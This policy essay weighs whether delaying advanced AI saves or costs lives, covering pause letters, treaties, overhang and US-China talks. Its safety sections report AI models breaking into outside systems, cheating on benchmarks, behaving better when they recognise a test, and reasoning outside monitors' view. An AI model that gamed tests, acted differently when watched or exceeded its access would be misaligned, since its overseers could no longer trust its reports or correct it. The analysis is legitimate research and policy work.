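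The reactors already worked, so better physics would not have prevented these deaths. This supports both Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions limit the benefits of technology and Andreessen's complaint that slowing a technology can kill people. But the main reason people give for slowing AI is that it could kill everyone, and no reactor accident could do that.

The explosion of the Chernobyl reactor in 1986 also caused much of the delay. Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang estimate that the world lost hundreds of millions of years of life because fewer reactors were built afterwards. Someone who wants AI's benefits soon should therefore worry about a serious accident, because the backlash could delay those benefits far longer than a year of extra testing would.

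Drug regulation is a closer parallel. Dale Gieringer estimated in 1985 that slow approval by the FDA caused 21,000 to 120,000 American deaths a decade, while its extra caution, compared with foreign regulators, prevented 5,000 to 10,000. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) found that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. Patients gained these years without any improvement in how scientists design drugs.

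### When haste did harm

In the 1980s, the FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppress irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors with many irregular beats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them the drugs, assuming this would help them live longer. When researchers ran a trial that counted deaths, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

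The doctors had relied on a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about. Amodei wants regulators to develop more of these, particularly for ageing, because researchers cannot wait fifty years to find out whether a treatment extends life. He is right that without surrogate endpoints, treatments for ageing could hardly reach people alive today. But relying on them would expose patients to the same kind of mistake, and a treatment for ageing might go to billions of healthy people.

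Doctors could stop prescribing the heart drugs once they knew the drugs were harmful, but nobody could correct the mistake of launching a superintelligence that killed everyone. Although the medical cases are a good guide to how fast people should test what AI invents, they are therefore a poor guide to how fast people should build the AI.

### What would make a delay costly or cheap

Delaying capable AI would do the most harm if it could pick drug targets that affect the disease, so that far more drugs passed Phase 2, and if regulators were ready to test them quickly. The delay would do little harm if good candidates were already waiting for trials, but no one has shown that they are. The conference count of 117 drugs doesn't seem large, and drugs most often fail in Phase 2 because people don't understand the disease well enough. More capable AI might help with that, so institutions can't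 be the only limit.

A doubling of medical progress seems a reasonable middle guess, well above what AI-designed drugs have achieved so far and well below Amodei's forecast. If so, a year's delay would lead to between 3 and 16 million extra deaths, depending on how many deaths medicine can eventually prevent. The lower figure is a twentieth of the often-quoted 62 million, and the higher is roughly the World Health Organization's estimate of extra deaths in the first two years of Covid.

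Governments could save lives during a delay in AI development by paying for more trials and hiring more reviewers. In the example with 300 candidate drugs and 100 trial places, doubling the places would bring patients as many extra drugs as doubling the success rate. But as the queue disappeared, each further year of delay would do more harm, because trials would have room for the drugs a better AI could design.

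## What extra time would buy

If capable AI would double the pace of medical progress, delaying it by a year would lead to between 3 and 16 million extra deaths, or 0.04% to 0.2% of everyone alive. The delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more percentage points than that. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, cutting it by just over a fiftieth would be enough even at the higher death toll. Someone who agrees with the median superforecaster that the risk is 0.38% would need the delay to cut it by between a tenth and a half, depending on the death toll.

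People who think the danger is large can therefore favour a delay without knowing exactly what it would achieve. But the delay would help only if researchers used it to make AI safer or governments used it to prepare.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. If the companies refused, the signatories wanted governments to make them stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Musk.

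No leading company paused, and Musk announced a new AI company of his own that July. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so a six-month pause might hardly have changed its plans. When people worried about AI held a debate on pausing later that year, the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Most of them expected the companies to continue much as before once it ended, but with faster chips.

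Some of what the signatories wanted happened without a pause in training, though their letter may have helped bring it about. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House they would have their models tested before release, partly by independent experts. In September Anthropic published its first policy for tightening safeguards as its models became more capable.

In hindsight, Amodei thinks nobody had a good use for the extra months that a pause in 2023 would have given, because studying the models of the time was like studying psychology in bacteria. This is a little unfair to the signatories of the pause letter, who did ask for safety rules, and it underrates research on simple models. In October 2023, researchers at Anthropic separated the tangled internal signals of a tiny single-layer network into recognisable concepts. By the following year they had found 30 million concepts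 in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

But that line of research has since become less of a priority. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, used to aim for a full account of how they work. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced a shift towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

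One of the newer tools requires a capable model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy describes a piece of the model's internal activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from those words alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activity. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training doesn't guarantee that a description is true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

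Today's models also give researchers real misconduct to study, and they haven't finished examining it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. In August it found a fourth case, dating from January, in transcripts the first search had missed. Amodei seems right that a spare year would be far more useful now than in 2023.

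### A year or two, or many years?

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. He doesn't believe anyone is a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research.

Part of this disagreement is about how much safety is enough. Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety work halves it every year. Two years would bring a great reduction, to 5%, but reaching 0.1% would take nearly eight. On these assumptions, Amodei and Lifland would both be right about the time needed, and they would disagree about whether to launch at 5%. In November, though, Amodei also said that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he didn't say how long that would take.

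The rest of the disagreement is about the kind of work that remains. Engineers find a fault in one model, fix it and check the next, and more time lets them repeat this more often. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* (2025) argues that this process can't solve all of the problem. Once AI begins to improve itself quickly, safeguards that worked when each model was slightly stronger than the last may fail. Researchers would then need a method that works however capable the system becomes. Finding one may require a lot of deep thought by a single person, and such work has often taken decades.

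A common reply is that people only need to align AI researchers about as able as the best humans, which can then work on aligning the next generation, so people never have to align a vastly superior system themselves. If this is right, a year or two of ordinary engineering might be enough. However, the plan leaves the hardest part of the problem to systems whose honesty is still in doubt, and a mistake at the first step could carry through to all the others. Nobody has tried it, so it is a poor reason for confidence that a short delay will be enough.

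### Pausing now or at human level

People who want a pause also disagree about when it should start. Some would wait until AI reaches roughly human level, because they think it won't be catastrophically dangerous before then and will help with safety research once it gets there. Bostrom's "safety windfall" is one version of this argument. A country or company pausing alone has another reason to wait. It can pause without falling behind only for as long as its lead over its rivals lasts, so it should save its pause for the months when safety work achieves most.

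Nora Belrose opposed a pause altogether in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that alignment researchers produced mostly armchair theory before they had capable models to test, and that a halt would push the field back towards it.

Katja Grace, who surveyed AI researchers about the risk, has argued for pausing as soon as possible. MichaelDickens (2026) argues for the same in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, mainly on political grounds. Human-level AI will be worth so much money that companies will lobby hard against stopping. Such AI will also speed up work on capabilities at least as much as work on safety, and probably more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If one person in a garage can do what used to take a team of PhDs, secret research will be much harder to catch. And AI that can replace human labour may change society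 so much that a plan made beforehand no longer suits the circumstances.

MichaelDickens also doubts that a leading company would choose to use up its lead. The company would have to weigh a guaranteed loss of profit against a possible disaster, and it would always have a motive to decide that the danger was still some way off. But if AI starts taking people's jobs, voters may become angry enough to demand a pause that they wouldn't support today.

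The two camps mostly argue about different quantities. A planned pause removes, on average,

$$\text{chance that it happens}\times\text{share of the risk it removes if it does}.$$

If a year's pause today would remove 10% of the risk and a year's pause at human level would remove 50%, the later pause is better to plan for unless it is less than a fifth as likely to happen. People who want to wait focus on how much risk the later pause would remove, while MichaelDickens focuses on whether it would happen. He has the stronger case where a pause depends on companies' goodwill. The case for waiting would be stronger if a law already required a pause at a set level of capability, because the decision would no longer rest with people under pressure to continue.

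The choice between pausing as soon as possible and pausing at human level may soon disappear. MichaelDickens admits that AI might already be at human level by the time governments are ready to act. METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, while recent AI laws have taken years. Anyone who wants a pause at either point should probably start drafting the rules now.

### How fast safety is improving

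Some safety work does finish on schedule. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 2027 to build an automated system that could find ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October, less than eight months after setting the goal. However, this work concerns misuse by people, where engineers can count how often an attack succeeds.

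It has been harder to predict when researchers will understand the models themselves. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and bet that researchers would have something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. With 2027 a few weeks away, Lindsey writes that tools that turn a model's internal activity into text are promising and that Anthropic uses them in its monitoring, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

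Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, but this older safeguard is getting weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of any extra year would therefore go to replacing this safeguard.

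Misbehaviour seems to be falling from one model to the next, at least at some companies. Mythos 5.1 attacked 200 times less often than Mythos 5 in the British scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat. The next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time.

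But peralice also ran one of these tasks with an added line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. So some of the improvement may come from the newer model recognising tests. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice tried only one added line, picked as the most telling of those in an earlier post, so the exact numbers don't mean much. The result is consistent with Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of the audit transcripts, awareness of being tested shaped something the model did, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic didn't say how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

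The results also depend heavily on what the testers measure, so a change of method can easily hide a year of progress or look like one. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are also the same model, which cheated in more than half of peralice's trials and attacked in 0.3% of the British ones. Two audits of cheating on cybersecurity tasks also got very different results. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs it checked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models and found that they passed by cheating in about 15% of attempts, about fifty times NIST's rate.

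Companies also differ widely in how often their models cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of trials and Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, did so in 62.8%. A delay would give the careless companies time, though no particular reason, to copy what the careful ones already do. If they did, the average model might improve more than it would from a year of new research.

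The companies' own risk assessments don't show a trend either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives its conclusions in phrases such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the company's choice of risk category "a function of vibes", although he thinks it usually chooses well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" because the summer's incidents had made the company less certain. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the risk at "low". It reported that, without its usual safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, but resisted hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent at least as well as Opus 5.

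Nobody yet knows how much a year of safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe. McAleese's one percentage point and Bostrom's 10% of the remaining risk are both assumptions that none of these measurements can confirm or refute. This uncertainty may not matter much to someone who thinks the risk is high and is considering a single year's delay, but it matters a great deal when choosing between one year and ten.

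### What governments built between 2023 and 2026

The second use of extra time is to prepare institutions. In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. By November it had become the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which ran the test that exposed Mythos 5. The United States announced its own institute that November.

Laws took longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT took effect in August 2025. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first safety bill in 2024. Its milder successor, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei lists similar transparency laws in New York and Illinois, all of which Anthropic supported.

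| Institution or rule | Work began | In effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | April 2023 | November 2023 | 7 months |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 4 months |
| California's SB 53, counting the vetoed bill | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months |
| White House Accord's minimum controls | September 2026 | Due January 2027 | 4 months |

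(The figure for the Accord leaves out the time it took to draft.)

The Accord was quick partly because it is voluntary. Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it covers companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six companies have until 31 December to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of their models, and until 31 January to set minimum standards. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that they "will aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January. Companies that choose their own auditors and write their own standards could meet all these deadlines without becoming much safer. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord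 legal force.

Governments can also undo AI rules during a delay. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. A two-year delay that spans an election may leave a country with fewer rules than it had at the start.

### Do governments prepare, or wait for an accident?

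The British institute, the EU rules and the California law all came before any serious accident with AI, so governments do sometimes use time to prepare. But most of what American governments had built by mid-2026 was for gathering information. The Accord came about eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and one of the controls it calls for is meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

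American drug law developed in much the same way. Reformers put a bill to strengthen it before Congress in 1933, but it still hadn't passed by the autumn of 1937, when a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Because the bill already existed, Congress was able to add a requirement that companies show a drug is safe before selling it, and pass the law by the following June.

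Accidents therefore seem to prompt action that earlier preparation makes possible. METR could send investigators into OpenAI in August 2026 because it had spent years learning how to test models. If governments used a delay to draft laws, train inspectors and decide who would be in charge in an emergency, they could respond much faster to the next scare. But this helps only if the first serious accident is recoverable, so institutions that act only after an accident offer little protection against extinction.

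AI's abilities can also scare people before it does any harm. Amodei thinks Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, did more than years of warnings to persuade officials that AI matters for national security. Demonstrations like this are a safer way to get officials' attention than actual harm.

### Can people learn to govern AI without living with it?

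Amodei thinks that detailed laws would have been premature in 2023 and 2024. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage. Lawmakers could tell that AI might become dangerous but not how, so they would probably have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws first, and Amodei now wants binding rules because the dangers have become clearer.

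The EU's experience partly supports his view. The Commission's 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later. But they could do so fairly quickly because a bill was already going through Parliament.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that OpenAI should release steadily stronger systems so that people and institutions could adapt to each one before the next arrived. On this view, a delay also postpones learning. If developers had waited until 2030 to build agents, people would not have known in 2026 that a thousand of them might share a secret message board and attack another company.

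This is a good argument against stopping for a long time while AI is still weak, but a less convincing one against slowing down now. People are still learning to use the models they already have, and government agencies are further behind than most. A slower pace would give them more time with each generation. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 84-fold in the 23 months that California took to get its law into force. If pacing stretched the doubling time to 7.2 months, they would grow about 9-fold. Models would still change a good deal before new rules applied, but legislators' experience with the old ones would be much more relevant.

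## Whether a delay can be enforced, and whether it can be ended

So far, this report has weighed the harms and benefits of a delay in which the whole world waits. If one company or country stops and the others carry on, capable AI still arrives, perhaps a few months later and perhaps from a less careful developer. Fewer people would die waiting for cures than in a worldwide delay, because a cure discovered in Shanghai also works in Boston, but the gain in safety would be smaller too. A country that stopped would mainly lose power, since its economy and army would come to depend on technology that a rival controlled.

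### The argument from rivalry

Opponents of a slowdown in the United States often argue that China would build capable AI first, so the danger from AI would remain and an authoritarian government would have the technology. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that in September 2026 Trump gave this reason for refusing to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei favours pacing but gives the same reason for rejecting a pause.

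The argument depends on how far behind China is. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Recent reports disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3%, the smallest on record. The following month, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs).

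A gap of a few percent in index score can take months to close. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, a lag Epoch AI equates to 8 points on its index. That is about 5% of Claude Fable 5's score of 162.

A seven-month lead allows a total delay of seven months before rivals catch up. If every American company stopped, Chinese companies would catch up in seven months. If the American companies worked at half speed instead, this would take fourteen months, but they would have made only seven months' progress by then, so the delay would still be seven months.

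The value of those months depends on when the leader uses them. If safety work removes a steady 10% of the risk each year, seven months would reduce a 20% risk only to 18.8%. At the faster rates Bostrom assumes for the period just after capable AI arrives, the same seven months would reduce it to 12.8%. If those rates are right, the leader should save its lead until then.

A single company could delay for less time than the country could without losing its lead, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. To make use of the longer national lead, they would have to slow down together, through the domestic rules or agreements discussed earlier. Chinese companies' progress might also slow as they drew level, since distillation helps a company catch up with a rival but not overtake it.

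Rivalry is therefore a strong argument against stopping alone for years. It is weaker against stopping together, as an invented example shows. Suppose each government values winning the race at 100, losing it at 20, and developing AI safely and jointly after a halt at 60. A catastrophe is worth nothing to either. If each has an even chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is $x$, racing is worth $60(1-x)$, so both would do better to halt. But either might agree to halt and then cheat. If the other side catches the cheat with probability $d$, and the race then resumes, cheating is worth

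$$(1-x)(100-40d),$$

and it pays whenever this is more than 60. If both governments put the risk at 10%, inspectors have to catch at least 83% of cheats to remove the temptation. At 20% they have to catch 63%, and above 40% neither government would want to cheat even if it were sure of getting away with it. The more dangerous leaders believe AI to be, the less they have to rely on inspections.

### The autumn 2026 talks

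China's first response to the American calls for a slowdown was hostile. TechRadar reports that Beijing called them "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, so Beijing may have been objecting more to that claim than to a slowdown. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI.

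Nevertheless, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, even as Trump rejected guardrails in public. At the White House that day, Xi Jinping called for safeguards and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). In its account of the meeting, China proposed further dialogue and joint efforts to prevent misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). The leaders also agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

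The US and Chinese leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

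Misuse is probably the easiest subject for the United States and China to agree on, because neither wants criminals to have bioweapons. A shared slowdown would be much harder, since each would have to give up something it wants and let the other verify that it had. The chip restrictions could help or hurt. They give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to work on safety, and China has more reason to accept a tie if it expects to lose the race. But they also give Beijing grounds to suspect that American talk of safety is a way to stay ahead.

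### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause. In the one he finds most attractive, the leading developer uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. This pause needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the evidence of danger is strong, the competitor might agree to pause too.

A government moratorium could last longer, and might last too long. Bostrom thinks that risk is lower if officials impose the moratorium for technical reasons than if it follows a mass movement that makes the very idea of superintelligence shameful. A law allowing any system that meets a safety standard might be better in theory, but legislators would struggle to define the standard precisely.

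An international ban with good inspections could cover military projects, which a national moratorium might exempt. It is also the form of delay most likely to become permanent, because development couldn't continue anywhere. Bostrom is more open to a limited version, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

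He lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, if careful countries forbid developing capable AI, researchers and money may move to countries with weaker rules or into secret projects, so the people who end up building it are those who care least about safety.

Governments may also exempt national security from a delay. Chips and staff would then move from civilian companies to the armed forces, where the aims are more destructive and outsiders see less. An embedded evaluator can publish a report on a company, but probably not on a secret weapons programme. A leader planning a coup would also find AI more useful if the army already controlled it.

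A pause can also come too early. If people stop while models are still weak and see no benefit, they may refuse to stop later, when it matters more. Bostrom fears a similar loss of trust if people ignore a call for a pause and no disaster follows. The 2023 letter was ignored and no catastrophe followed, yet more than 1,000 AI company employees called for pacing tools three years later.

### Overhang

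Bostrom also worries about overhang, the computing power and better methods that build up during a halt and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that each year, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third. If the computing power available for the largest training run also doubles every year, effective computing power, which combines the two, grows sixfold a year. After a four-year halt on training, the first new run could then have $6^4$, or about 1,300, times as much effective computing power as the last one before the halt.

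Without the halt, developers would have reached the same point after four years, but in steps, and they could have studied each model before building the next. The danger of overhang is therefore that four years of progress could arrive in a few months, not that powerful AI would arrive sooner.

However, a halt should also slow investment. Few companies would buy chips for training runs that the law forbids, and researchers can't be sure that a method works at scale until they try it. The table shows how much difference this could make, though the growth rates in the second row are guesses.

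| What happens during a four-year halt | Growth per year | Jump when it ends | Normal progress this equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods improve as before | 6 times | 1,300 times | 4 years |
| Both slow sharply | 1.8 times | 10 times | 1.3 years |
| Methods stop improving, chips pile up | 2 times | 16 times | 1.5 years |

Companies would still buy chips to run existing models, and they could later use many of the same chips for training, so the truth may well lie between the first two rows. The jump happens only if all the limits end at once. If governments raised the limit on training step by step, developers would use up the overhang gradually, which could avoid most of the danger. But if the treaty collapsed into a race, the whole overhang would be released when it was most dangerous.

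Better training methods also make a halt harder to enforce. If training efficiency keeps tripling every year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train today will take $10^{24}$ in about four years and $10^{22}$ in a little over eight. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary computers.

### A treaty to halt development

For this reason, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, restricts research as well as training. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every country, because if only those two halted, others might catch up within a couple of years.

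The treaty would forbid any training run above $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about $4\times10^{24}$ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid training an equivalent model in the same way. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis.

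Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s would take two to five years to perform $10^{24}$ operations. Intelligence agencies would use sales records and electricity consumption to look for undeclared chips. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the declared ones.

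Verifying the research ban is harder, because a few people with ordinary computers could break it. Scher and colleagues rely on there being few experts, and estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Under their proposal, officials would interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could demand entry to a site within 24 hours if a country were suspected of cheating. But every member of the executive council would have to approve the inspection, and its first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. The clause is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it. A veto by either country would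 at least look suspicious, and both would keep their own spies.

The bigger difficulty is that the draft dates from 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that existing models couldn't do much to help create superintelligence and that controlling the training of new ones was therefore enough. They warned that once models could do such research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used them, which is much harder. AI probably already drives much of Anthropic's faster progress, so inspectors might need to do this from the first day.

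A country could leave the agreement after twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the other members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues also mention kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

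The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that development might resume once alignment researchers have succeeded for years and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to carry out the development. These conditions are sensible, but none comes with a test that governments could use to decide whether they had met it.

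### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a different proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. It aims to delay superintelligence until about 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains that the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones. Each would then move its chips to data centres that the other could audit. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.

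The project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret effort using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. The time estimate depends on how fast the secret researchers improve their methods. If their methods improved threefold each year, then after just under four years the hidden chips could do as much as all of a country's chips can do today.

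Development never fully stops under Plan A. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models beneath a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, the companies pause at the level of the best human experts. Millions or billions of these systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where other AIs and people watch them. Once people are very certain that AI is fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they can go on to build superintelligence.

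| | Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What governments limit | Size of training runs, and research | Capability of models |
| How they verify it | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews with researchers | Joint control of chip supply, audited data centres |
| When development resumes | When alignment methods have a long record and wide support | Early 2030s, with a pause at top human level |
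| Expected length | Possibly decades | Superintelligence around 2040 |

Plan A would give people most of AI's benefits much sooner, but it would rely on keeping billions of very capable systems under control. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to keep about 1,200 weaker agents apart. Those agents had far worse safeguards than the plan calls for, but they were also much less capable than the best human experts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the plan is a proposal, not a prediction. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow it.

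Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, would accept either agreement. If talks failed, he would also try to slow China down, so that the United States could take longer without losing its lead.

### Too long or too short

Bostrom fears a permanent ban, while *Introducing Plan A* warns that an agreement to slow AI development will collapse before anyone has made use of the delay. Nuclear agreements support the second fear. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian weapons for decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 as a result of its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A treaty with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten years and a 0.6% chance of surviving a century.

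Some restrictions do last. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret unless officials chose to release it, even when a private citizen had worked it out. Congress relaxed the rules in 1954 so that companies could build reactors, but secrecy has now been the default for eighty years. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. A 1979 case over a magazine's plan to describe how a hydrogen bomb works might have led to a ruling, but the government dropped it.

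Biologists ended their own moratorium much sooner. In 1974, leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, in case the experiments created new diseases. In February 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed to resume most of this work with precautions matched to the danger, but still ruled out the riskiest experiments. By 1982, diabetics could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria.

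The biologists wanted to resume their experiments, had the authority to do so and could judge each one separately. Under the secrecy law, information stays secret until an official releases it, and officials risk more by releasing a dangerous secret than by keeping a harmless one. The treaty by Scher and colleagues is closer to the secrecy law, because it continues until governments agree to change it. But far more money depends on capable AI than on publishing bomb designs, so the pressure to end a ban would be much greater.

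An agreement between rivals therefore seems more likely to collapse early than to become permanent. Bostrom himself expects that competition would probably prevent endless delay unless a single power or an international body controlled the decision. His fear of endless delay still deserves weight, because permanent stagnation would be so grave and most adults alive today would die before even a fifty-year ban ended.

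Negotiators can influence how long a halt lasts by choosing what happens when governments disagree. Suppose the United States and China review a halt every three years, and each independently has an even chance of wanting to resume development. If both have to agree to resume, the halt lasts twelve years on average. If both have to agree to renew the halt, it lasts four years on average. If five governments all had to agree to resume, the average would be 96 years. Real governments influence one another, so the differences would be smaller, but a rule that requires renewal makes a permanent ban much less likely. However, it would also let a single government end the halt before the safety work was done.

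## Whether future generations change the answer

A government deciding whether to renew a halt must also decide whose interests to count. In Bostrom's basic model, a planner who counts only people now alive should wait about 8 months if the risk from AI starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year. On the same assumptions about AI, a planner who cares only about humanity's long-term survival should wait for decades.

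### Ten trillion lives a second

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with what looks like an argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly $10^{13}$ stars. If ten billion people could live around each, it would hold $10^{23}$ people at a time. Each second of delay in settling it would then mean that more than ten trillion people never live. If minds could run on computers powered by those stars, the figure would be about $10^{29}$.

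But Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could use them for a billion years, starting a year late would lose only a billionth of the total, while extinction would lose everything. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth 1% of a billion years, which is a delay of 10 million years. (Many writers now use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, according to the online reference entry *Astronomical waste*, but Bostrom meant the loss from delay.)

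The conclusion follows most directly for utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing. It also follows for anyone who thinks a good life counts fully no matter when it is lived or how many other people have good lives.

Bostrom said even then that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh safety against speed. If nobody alive today could live to enjoy the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some of them would live that long, and they would need the technology to arrive before they died. His 2026 paper works out one side of this earlier comparison, so it does not reflect a change of mind.

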